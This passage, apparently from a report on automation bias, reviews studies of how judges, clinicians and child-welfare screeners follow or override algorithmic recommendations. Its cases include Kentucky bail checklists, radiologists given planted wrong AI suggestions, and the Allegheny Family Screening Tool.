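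Within a day of an arrest, a pretrial officer, who worked for the court, phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided within minutes. The officer had already filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, worth up to 24 points. For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and a previous felony conviction added 1. A score of up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the score.

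On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail. High-risk defendants got no recommendation, and the checklist stayed the same. The law called for a large change, because about 90% of defendants were low or moderate risk and judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match existing practice, the recommendation would have had to stop at a checklist score of 3 points instead of 13. Judges could still override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

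Albright first compared low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who had the recommendation, with high-risk defendants over time. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group, from a base of 31%, which is an increase of about half. There was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Some of the increase may have come from the risk levels rather than the recommendation, because the law also required officers and judges to discuss those levels, which had previously been optional.

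Albright's main design therefore compares defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly alike, but after June 2011 only those with 13 came with a recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for those with 13 points and "high" for those with 14, and previous felony convictions were more common just above the line. Those differences already existed before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier gap in lenient bail from the later one. She then did the same at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not.

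| Gap in lenient bail at the cut-off, in percentage points | Before the law | After the law | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate v. high (13 v. 14 points) | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |
| Low v. moderate (5 v. 6 points) | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

The second row suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases when they were optional, because the label made about 80% as much difference before the law as after it. The remaining 20% could explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 percentage points in the first row, which leaves 4.6 to 6.2 for the recommendation itself. Only 16% of defendants who scored 14 points got lenient bail, so Albright puts the effect at a 30–40% increase for defendants near the line. Her March 2024 version had put it at 50%.

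She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. A judge hardly needs a checklist to see that such a person is low risk, so the label should add no new information. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from 66%.

Albright compares two theories of how a recommendation affects judges. If it matters only because it conveys a prediction, nothing should have changed for judges who already knew the risk level. If it reduces the repercussions judges face for some mistakes, lenient bail should have increased wherever the recommendation applied, and it did. The argument relies on only lenient mistakes being visible, since nobody learns how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Albright told the Minneapolis Fed writer McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, that after the law "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go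 to the legislature". In the illustrative model, *F* fell for judges who followed a recommendation to release.

### Other explanations for the Kentucky result

The study separates the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction well. It is less able to show why the recommendation worked, because factors other than fear of blame could also have influenced the judges.

The judges may simply have obeyed the law. Albright describes the policy as a recommendation, but *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), the relevant section of the Kentucky statutes, is worded as a command. The court "shall order" the release of a low-risk defendant and "shall release" a moderate-risk one. A judge with no fear of criticism might have followed that wording out of duty, which would also produce a jump at the cut-off. Judges could still disagree with the checklist, because the command concerned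 the risk a defendant poses and the 2011 section did not mention the checklist. A 2014 text of the section added an explicit duty to consider the risk assessment. Judges did disagree in practice. Among defendants who scored 13, lenient bail rose by about 10 percentage points from 18%, so most still faced money bail. Whether judges were moved by duty or by protection from blame, the motive was too weak to decide the typical case near the cut-off.

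Saving effort is a less convincing explanation, because a few words on the phone take little effort. The requirement for written reasons in drug cases took effect on the same day and could have pushed judges towards release. But it applied whatever the defendant's score, and judges granted lenient bail to high-risk defendants about as often as before.

The recommendation may also have changed judges' views of what is normal. A judge who hears that the legislature wants moderate-risk people released learns where others would set the threshold for release, and may sincerely adopt the same standard. Albright's informational theory does not cover this possibility, because it considers only information about the defendant. Anchoring on the recommendation would produce the same pattern in the data. An abstract of Albright's paper on the Minneapolis Fed's website attributes the result to a change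 in "the cost of certain decisions" without mentioning liability, which is broad enough to include some of these possibilities.

Another weakness is that Albright had less than twelve weeks of data from before the law, because the state had revised the checklist in March 2011. Her estimates for those weeks are much less precise than the later ones, and both the 6.2-point and 80% figures depend on them.

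It is harder to explain why the effect faded if judges followed the tool to protect themselves from blame. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases and found that the change in bail setting eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points after the law, but more than half of that increase had disappeared by the start of 2016. The legislature had not withdrawn its recommendation, so judges should still have been able to point to it. Perhaps they found that the public blamed them anyway, or that nobody objected when they overrode the tool. Kentucky also switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so the later years involve a different tool. Judges may have gradually stopped following a new instruction, which would explain the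 decline at least as well as protection from blame does.

Albright's reading is plausible and fits her observation that New York judges ordering releases after bail reform routinely said in court that the law had forced them to. But her data don't measure blame. A better test would keep the tool the same and vary how much judges have to fear from a mistake.

### Judges before an election

A judge facing voters in a few weeks has more to lose if a released defendant commits a crime than a colleague whose term has years to run. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, compared the bail decisions of these two groups of judges around competitive partisan elections. Their data cover 38,953 hearings between November 2016 and July 2019 before 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017.

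The tool recommended detention in a fifth of the hearings. Over the whole period, judges released 67% of the defendants whom the tool would have detained. Just before an election, however, judges on the ballot became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain, and their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. This timing makes the change hard to attribute to new information or growing trust in the software.

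This finding supports the idea that judges respond to the personal consequences of mistakes, but it doesn't show that the recommendation made those consequences worse. Even without a tool, an anxious judge would probably detain more high-risk defendants, whom the tool also recommends detaining. The judge's own caution would then increase agreement with the tool. Separating the two explanations would require comparing defendants of nearly equal risk on either side of the recommendation's cut-off, as in Kentucky, before and after an election.

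Despite the extra agreement, the rate at which defendants missed court or faced a new arrest hardly changed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2022), by the same three economists, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so it is somewhat surprising that fewer overrides didn't help more. There may be too few cases to detect an effect. Judges on the ballot heard 9,513 of the cases, about a fifth of them with a recommendation to detain. If those detention recommendations were spread evenly over the 33 months, only about 170 would fall in the three months before the vote.

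## What happens when clinicians are given wrong advice?

Researchers who study bail can rarely say which recommendations were wrong, but in medicine a biopsy or a panel of specialists can usually settle what a scan showed. Experimenters can therefore mix wrong answers in with right ones and count how many clinicians accept the wrong ones.

### Mammograms with planted errors

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2023 mammogram study described earlier, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for breast images, which helps determine what care a woman gets next. They believed a new AI system was suggesting the categories, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong.

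| Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society that published the study. Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Every group rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so the radiologists were not simply copying. The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that put an image in too high a category, a mistake more likely to cause needless tests than a missed cancer.

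Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If they would have scored 60% alone, for example, right suggestions raised their score by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. A later experiment with written cases measured clinicians' unaided accuracy. Miliard reports in *JAMA research* that accuracy rose by 4.4% when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by more than 11% when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and explaining those predictions did not prevent the decline.

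### Doctors who had learned to question a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that the computer scientist Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram study, who had no special preparation for an unreliable system, these doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, conventional sources, or both. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of each group chose to look at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

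The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Doctors earned points for naming up to three plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or counted against each, for their final choice and for sensible next steps. Three other doctors marked the answers without knowing which doctors had received the wrong advice.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
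| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in the characteristics the model includes. Random assignment tends to even out such characteristics, but with only 22 doctors in each group, one group can easily end up stronger by chance. The adjustment widened the gap here, so the doctors who received the errors probably started with a slight advantage, worth about 2 points on the reasoning score. Unequal numbers of completed cases could have a similar effect. The choice between raw and adjusted figures matters little, because both raw gaps lie well inside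 the adjusted intervals.

These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the adjusted loss in those cases was about 28 points. If the errors also had no effect on doctors who never looked at ChatGPT, the loss among those who did look was closer to 40 points.

The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make these doctors immune. It can't show that the training was useless, because there was no untrained group, and *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point as well. (In a later trial, on-screen reliability ratings raised trained doctors' scores by 7.6 points, as *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports.)

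The trial also had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice but not with no advice. Good advice may have helped a great deal. In another trial by Qazi's team, 58 doctors in Pakistan averaged 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources, according to the team's university, LUMS. The scores from the two trials aren't comparable, but with a benefit of that size, doctors who got three good recommendations and three bad ones could still have done better overall than they would have done alone.

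### Is the machine to blame, or the mistake?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also object that wrong information from any source misleads doctors. If they are right, the doctors in Qazi's trial might have done just as badly if the same errors had come from a referral letter or a colleague. The trial would then be evidence of how doctors use advice generally, rather than of a problem specific to automation.

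Researchers can test whether the supposed source of wrong advice matters by giving doctors identical advice and varying only its label, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did in their Dutch school experiments. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, did this with 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was accurate for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some doctors read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

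Wrong advice greatly reduced diagnostic accuracy under either label, with no significant difference between the two. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, 42% got both of their wrong-advice cases wrong and 17% got both right. Among radiologists, 28% got both wrong and 28% got both right. Radiologists also rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but it influenced their diagnoses no less. Doctors' stated trust in AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they use its advice.

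This result favours Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, though it isn't conclusive. Software differs from a colleague in more than its label, and the advice in the experiment had none of the fluency or length of a chatbot's answer. The experiment also had no group without advice to show how many doctors would have erred anyway. A better test would give doctors a model's real mistakes, in its own words, telling some that the advice came from the model and others that it came from a colleague, while a third group worked unaided.

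Even if the objection is right about the psychology, hospitals have reason to worry about software in particular. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, whereas software may show its answer first. Doctors can also question a colleague. A faulty model can repeat its mistake for every similar patient in every hospital that uses it, while a colleague's mistake usually affects one patient.

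### When patients' outcomes contradict the tool

Doctors who accept one wrong suggestion might still notice if the tool is repeatedly wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 doctors in total. Each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

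The classification was worthless because the drug worked equally well in both groups. It helped both in the first experiment and neither in the second. Afterwards, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 doctors) | Experiment 2 (118 doctors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
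| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| Gave the drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
| Gave the drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| True effectiveness | 50 | 0 |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

Because the doctors followed the labels, they never saw some of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average doctor left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. The doctors could still have compared the treated patients in the two groups, who recovered at the same rate, but most apparently didn't.

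Not all of the error comes from the tool. In the first experiment, participants' average rating of the drug was almost exactly right for the "low sensitivity" group but too high for the other group. In the second, doctors thought a useless drug was moderately effective even for patients the tool had marked as poor candidates. People often credit a treatment that does nothing when most patients get better anyway. The tool's classification can explain only the gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups.

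The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them whether the classification system had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may therefore have been sensible, although they think the recoveries should at least have changed the ratings. Doctors who found the system more reliable did not follow it significantly more. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the classification as the work of an AI, which again suggests that people were trusting a label rather than a machine.

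Doctors on a real ward know far more about the disease, which should help them, but they seldom see 60 similar patients in a row or learn each result within seconds.

### What good advice is worth

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used a language model's own errors rather than planted ones, so the error rate was not fixed in advance. In the study, 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering, they saw the model's answer with passages it had cited from guidelines and a textbook, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

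Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 736 answers, 110 went from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. Some of the gain may have come from a second look at the question, since no group reconsidered without the model's help.

When a doctor was wrong and the model was right, the doctor switched to the model's answer in 110 of 171 cases, or 64%. When the doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35%. At those rates, the model would do more harm than good only if cases where only the doctor was right outnumbered cases where only the model was right by more than about 1.8 to 1. In this study, cases where only the model was right were 3.6 times as common. Experimenters who plant errors in the advice set this ratio themselves, so the net effect of advice in such an experiment is a poor guide to the net effect of a real tool.

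The citations, which should have helped doctors check the model, did not reliably protect them from its errors. Doctors who thought a passage supported the model's wrong answer gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 for those who saw no support. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the passages after seeing the model's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because the answer had already persuaded them, rather than the other way round. Chanda and colleagues could have separated these two explanations by varying the citations at random, but they did not.

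Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, which newer models have since surpassed. Those doctors had a median score of 76%, against 74% for doctors with only conventional resources. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the doctors so little. They may have written poor prompts or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

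In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners looked for cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a disorder of the lining of the gullet. They reached a wrong diagnosis despite a correct AI suggestion in 16% of cases, while a correct suggestion turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one in only 8%. Non-experts gained more from correct suggestions than experts did, so the scepticism that protects experienced clinicians from a tool's errors may also keep them from some of its benefit.

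### The Swedish mammography trial

In a trial of AI advice in Sweden's national breast screening programme, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, a risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each one, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. Radiologists still decided which women to recall.

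*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. With AI, they had 44% less reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. If radiologists looked less carefully when the software flagged nothing, the resulting omission errors should raise this number. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher.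 The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI screening if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that criterion.

The Swedish result combines the mistakes that the software led radiologists into with the cancers it helped them find, so it does not show how they behaved when the software was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* discusses a small eye-tracking study that examined this. Ten British screening radiologists read 60 mammograms with and without AI, and on cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. That is compatible with the Swedish result if the software misses few of the cancers that radiologists would have caught alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the Swedish trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, so some of the extra cancers it found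 may never have threatened anyone's health.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Clinicians dismiss most of the routine safety alerts that hospital software produces all day, though the same clinicians may follow a diagnostic suggestion. The dismissals may be a reasonable response to poor alerts rather than a sign of algorithm aversion.

The Epic Sepsis Model produces alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that when researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. At these rates, in every 1,000 stays the model would flag about 180 patients, only 22 of them with sepsis, and miss another 44 who had it.

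A doctor who dismissed every one of those alerts would be right seven times out of eight but would ignore 22 patients in serious danger. The dismissal rate alone can't show whether doctors are sensibly filtering out false alerts or have stopped reading them, just as an agreement rate can't show who is deciding. Telling the difference requires checking whether doctors dismiss false alerts more often than true ones.

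Clinicians who dismiss most alerts can still make omission errors, because they can feel reassured when no alert appears. Participants in the prescribing experiment seem to have been reassured in this way when the software failed to warn them. The sepsis model gave no alert for two out of every three patients with sepsis, so reassurance would have been misplaced in those cases. A doctor could not easily have noticed the problem at work, because doctors see alerts one patient at a time and the pattern appears only in totals across many patients.

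### From test cases to wards

An experiment with planted errors can show which clinicians are most affected by wrong advice, but not how many patients it harms, partly because real tools often have much lower error rates. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the suggestions wrong in the main part of their experiment, and half the recommendations in Qazi's treatment group contained errors. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Pathologists adopted the model's error and lost accuracy in 12 readings, which is a tenth of those in which it was wrong and about one in 440 of all assisted readings.

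Clinicians may also check a tool's advice less when the tool rarely errs. Experiments that plant errors in the advice may therefore understate how readily a clinician on a ward would accept any single error, even if they exaggerate the total harm there.

Real errors also tend to occur in different cases from planted ones. An experimenter can put a wrong answer into a case that most doctors would have got right, whereas a model's own mistakes are likely to cluster in cases that are hard for doctors too. In the data that Chanda and colleagues collected, doctors had already chosen a wrong answer in 44 of the 92 cases (48%) where the model was wrong, compared with 171 of the 644 (27%) where it was right. A model's own mistakes may therefore turn fewer right answers into wrong ones than planted mistakes would.

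The test setting can change how clinicians work. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compares radiologists' original screening decisions on 758 mammograms with decisions on the same images in a study where half the women had cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists wrongly flagged 2% of the healthy women. In the study, without AI, they flagged 33%, presumably because they had come to expect cancer. They also caught more of the cancers in the study, 81% compared with 61%.

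The AI, which its developers had calibrated for ordinary screening, then moved the study's radiologists back towards their usual caution about flagging women. With it, they wrongly flagged only 14% of the healthy women but found 23 fewer cancers than without it. In the Swedish trial, which had ordinary numbers of healthy women, radiologists found more cancers with AI, so this study taken alone would be misleading about AI's effect on cancer detection.

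Evidence from everyday care is more limited, and much of it doesn't isolate the effect of wrong advice. An older study examined software that reads electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning* reports that clinicians accepted the software's false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases, and that 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Clinicians evidently caught most of the errors, but unlike in vignette studies, real patients were treated for a condition they didn't have.

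*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reviews 102,059 online primary care visits. The clinician's diagnosis was on the AI's list in 84.2% of visits and ranked first in 60.9%. Because the clinicians could see the list, nobody can tell how many would have reached the same diagnosis without it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* comes closer to measuring influence. It reports a randomised trial in a real clinical setting, where some patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers could do little better than chance at telling from the specialists' notes which patients had used it. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The specialists were evidently not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but notes could miss subtler effects, and the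 trial did not examine what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

### Do clinicians lose the skill to disagree?

Clinicians can catch a tool's mistakes only if they can do the task without it, and regular use might erode that ability. The main direct evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors. They measured how often the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the rate in colonoscopies performed without AI fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI detection to 22.4% in the three months after.

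The fall is large enough to matter to patients, since a missed adenoma may become a cancer. But the study was not randomised, so the patients who had colonoscopies without AI after its introduction may have differed from those who came before. The time of year or a change in staffing could also have affected the detection rate. It is also unclear from the study whether the doctors had lost skill or had only become less attentive when the software was off. Inattention would probably be easier to reverse.

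The loss also has to be weighed against the software's benefit when it is on. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Patients may therefore be better off as long as the software is running and finds the adenoma. The danger is greatest when the software is unavailable or misses a growth that the doctor would once have spotted.

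Learning with AI from the start may have the opposite effect. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI detection did better in their later independent colonoscopies than doctors who had trained conventionally. By pointing out what beginners have overlooked, the system may teach them where to look, while experts have less to learn from it and more skill to lose. However, the study compared only six doctors, so differences in individual talent could easily explain the result.

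## Do child protection workers follow the risk score?

Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, the hotline staff who screened calls learned nothing about the outcomes of the reports they closed or passed to an investigator, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). They could not learn from experience which of their judgements had been wrong, and staff without such feedback can't easily learn when to distrust a score.

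In 2021 the American Civil Liberties Union counted 11 US states using predictive analytics in child welfare and another 15 that had considered it, according to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023). The best-known example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) calls the longest-lasting predictive tool in the field.

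### How the Allegheny tool sets a default

Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. The score can therefore affect only the other reports, such as the teacher's call about the hungry and unwashed pupil. These make up the large majority of reports and mostly allege neglect. The county investigated 44% of them between 2010 and 2019.

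A call screener takes the report, looks up the family in the county's records, runs the tool and writes a recommendation. A supervisor then decides. The screener's part takes 25 to 35 minutes on average, according to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), a study of staff experience. In that paper the screener sees the score before making a recommendation, but Cheng and colleagues (a different Cheng) have the recommendation come first. The order matters because a screener who makes a recommendation before seeing the score has less opportunity to anchor on it.

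The original tool also scored the risk of a further report, but the version that Rittenhouse and colleagues describe predicts only the chance that a court will order a child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It uses earlier reports and court, jail and birth records, but not race. The county has revised the model several times, and in November 2018 it stopped using data on public assistance.

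At both ends of the scale the number disappears, and the screener sees a notice with a default instead.

| Report | What the screener sees | Default | Who can depart from it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score above 17, with a child aged 16 or under | High-risk protocol, no number | Investigate | Only a supervisor |
| Score below 11, with no child under 12 | Low-risk protocol, no number | Close | The screening staff, without special approval |
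| Any other | The score | None | Not applicable |

The cut-offs have changed over time. The high-risk protocol developed from the "mandatory screen-in" rule described earlier, which covered 29% of the children in discretionary reports during the tool's first two years. The low-risk protocol initially covered only 4% of reports, so it could hardly affect the overall rate of investigation.

Supervisors already decide every report, so requiring their approval under the high-risk rule adds less work than it might seem to. Mainly, it requires them to document their reasons for closing a flagged report. The score is not used once an investigation begins, since investigators, who work from separate offices, do not see it.

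### What staff did when the scores were wrong

The tool's launch in August 2016 changed which reports staff investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 where staff could choose whether to investigate. The county investigated about 45% of them both before and after the launch, probably because it investigates as many as its resources allow. But after the launch, staff investigated more of the highest-scoring reports and fewer of the low- and moderate-scoring ones.

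Some of the scores shown to screeners were wrong because database queries returned zeros where the county did hold records. A family with a long history could therefore appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recomputed the score the tool should have shown for each report and compared it with the one the screener saw.

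Staff did not simply follow the displayed score, and they avoided many omission errors. If they had followed it, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score at the same rate, whether or not the score was correct. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group and for 15% in the second. Staff also investigated around 30% of the reports with the lowest displayed scores.

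Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. At the top, they investigated 66% of all the reports that the screen flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. The nine-point difference shows some resistance to commission errors, but staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly flagged families. They would have investigated some of these families without any flag. But before the launch, staff investigated 58% of reports in the mandatory group, and the wrongly flagged reports belonged below that group, so without the tool staff would be expected to investigate less than 58% of them. The flag probably led staff to investigate some families they would otherwise have screened out, though the data can't show how many.

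The screeners did not know about the software bug, which lasted until February 2019 according to Cheng and Chouldechova, although Cheng and colleagues treat the scores as correct from the end of 2017. The screeners could open the county's database, which still held the correct records, and they also had the caller's account. Staff who formed their own view of each family and gave the score little weight would have produced the same pattern without suspecting an error. Whether or not they suspected one, their independent access to the evidence protected families. That access would not have helped if the records had been wrong, because the screeners and the software would both have relied on them.

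De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34% of flagged reports, whereas Cheng and colleagues put the rate at 21%. Cheng and colleagues covered a slightly longer period, counted children rather than reports and treated any report that staff did not close outright as an investigation, all of which could contribute to the gap. At either rate, supervisors used their power to override often enough that the word "mandatory" is misleading.

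### Veterans and newcomers

The screeners in the fault study had mostly learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether later recruits would cope as well. Cheng and Chouldechova followed 76 screeners from December 2016 to December 2019. Eleven were veterans who handled at least 300 reports before the launch and at least 300 after it, 16 were regular staff who started after the launch, and 49 were temporary or occasional workers.

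The newer staff's decisions followed the score more closely. Veterans investigated more families at almost every score, even after the researchers accounted for the type of allegation, the children's ages and other recorded features of the report. Higher scores do not explain the difference, because the groups handled reports with nearly identical averages, 13.3 for veterans and 13.0 for the others. However, supervisors said they sometimes gave experienced staff the more complex cases, and the score may not reflect that complexity.

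Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that veterans were better at compensating for wrong scores. That is mildly reassuring about newcomers, but with only 11 veterans, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Nor could the researchers determine whose decisions were better, since they had no reliable measure of which children needed help. Veterans may have caught dangers that the software missed, or they may have investigated too many families. If newcomers agree more closely with the score because of how they learned the job, the county's decisions will follow the score more closely as veterans leave, even if policy doesn't change.

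### Did the tool narrow the racial gap?

About 13% of Allegheny's residents are Black, but half of the neglect reports involve a Black child. Critics feared that a model trained on such records would make the imbalance worse. Two studies report smaller racial gaps when staff use the tool, but they measure the change against different baselines.

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. Their hypothetical rule was to investigate every child who scored 15 or more and close the other cases.

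| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 points |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 points |
| Hypothetical rule, tool alone | 71% | 51% | 20 points |

The paper's main finding, that workers cut the disparity from 20 points to 9, compares the last two rows. The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the tool decide. The threshold of 15 also gives a larger gap than almost any other the researchers tried, though staff had the smaller gap at every threshold. The researchers chose 15 because the tool's "high risk" label began there and because it would have produced about as many investigations as staff made.

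Staff departed from this hypothetical rule for more than a third of the children, which makes blind deference unlikely. In interviews in 2021, screeners and supervisors described weighing the whole report and adjusting for what the tool left out. The tool was better than staff at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but staff were also trying to judge other things, including whether the child was safe at that moment.

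The first two rows show the change that families experienced, which is only 2.3 points. In these data, the gap shrank because the rate rose more for white children than for Black children. De-Arteaga and colleagues, looking at much of the same period, found a slight fall for Black children and a slight rise for white children. The two studies counted investigations differently, which may explain why they conflict on whether the tool made a visit to a Black family more likely.

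Rittenhouse and colleagues used 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 to compare the county before and after the tool's launch. Reports involving a Black child had been 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar risk scores and other characteristics, the gap had been 6.4 points and fell by 3.1, or about half.

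The effect was largest for scores of 18 to 20, where the default applies. The gap there fell by 6.0 points, or 65%. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then grew back, but the reduction among the high scores lasted. Screeners also became more alike. Before the launch, a few had treated Black and white families very differently, and afterwards such large differences were rarer.

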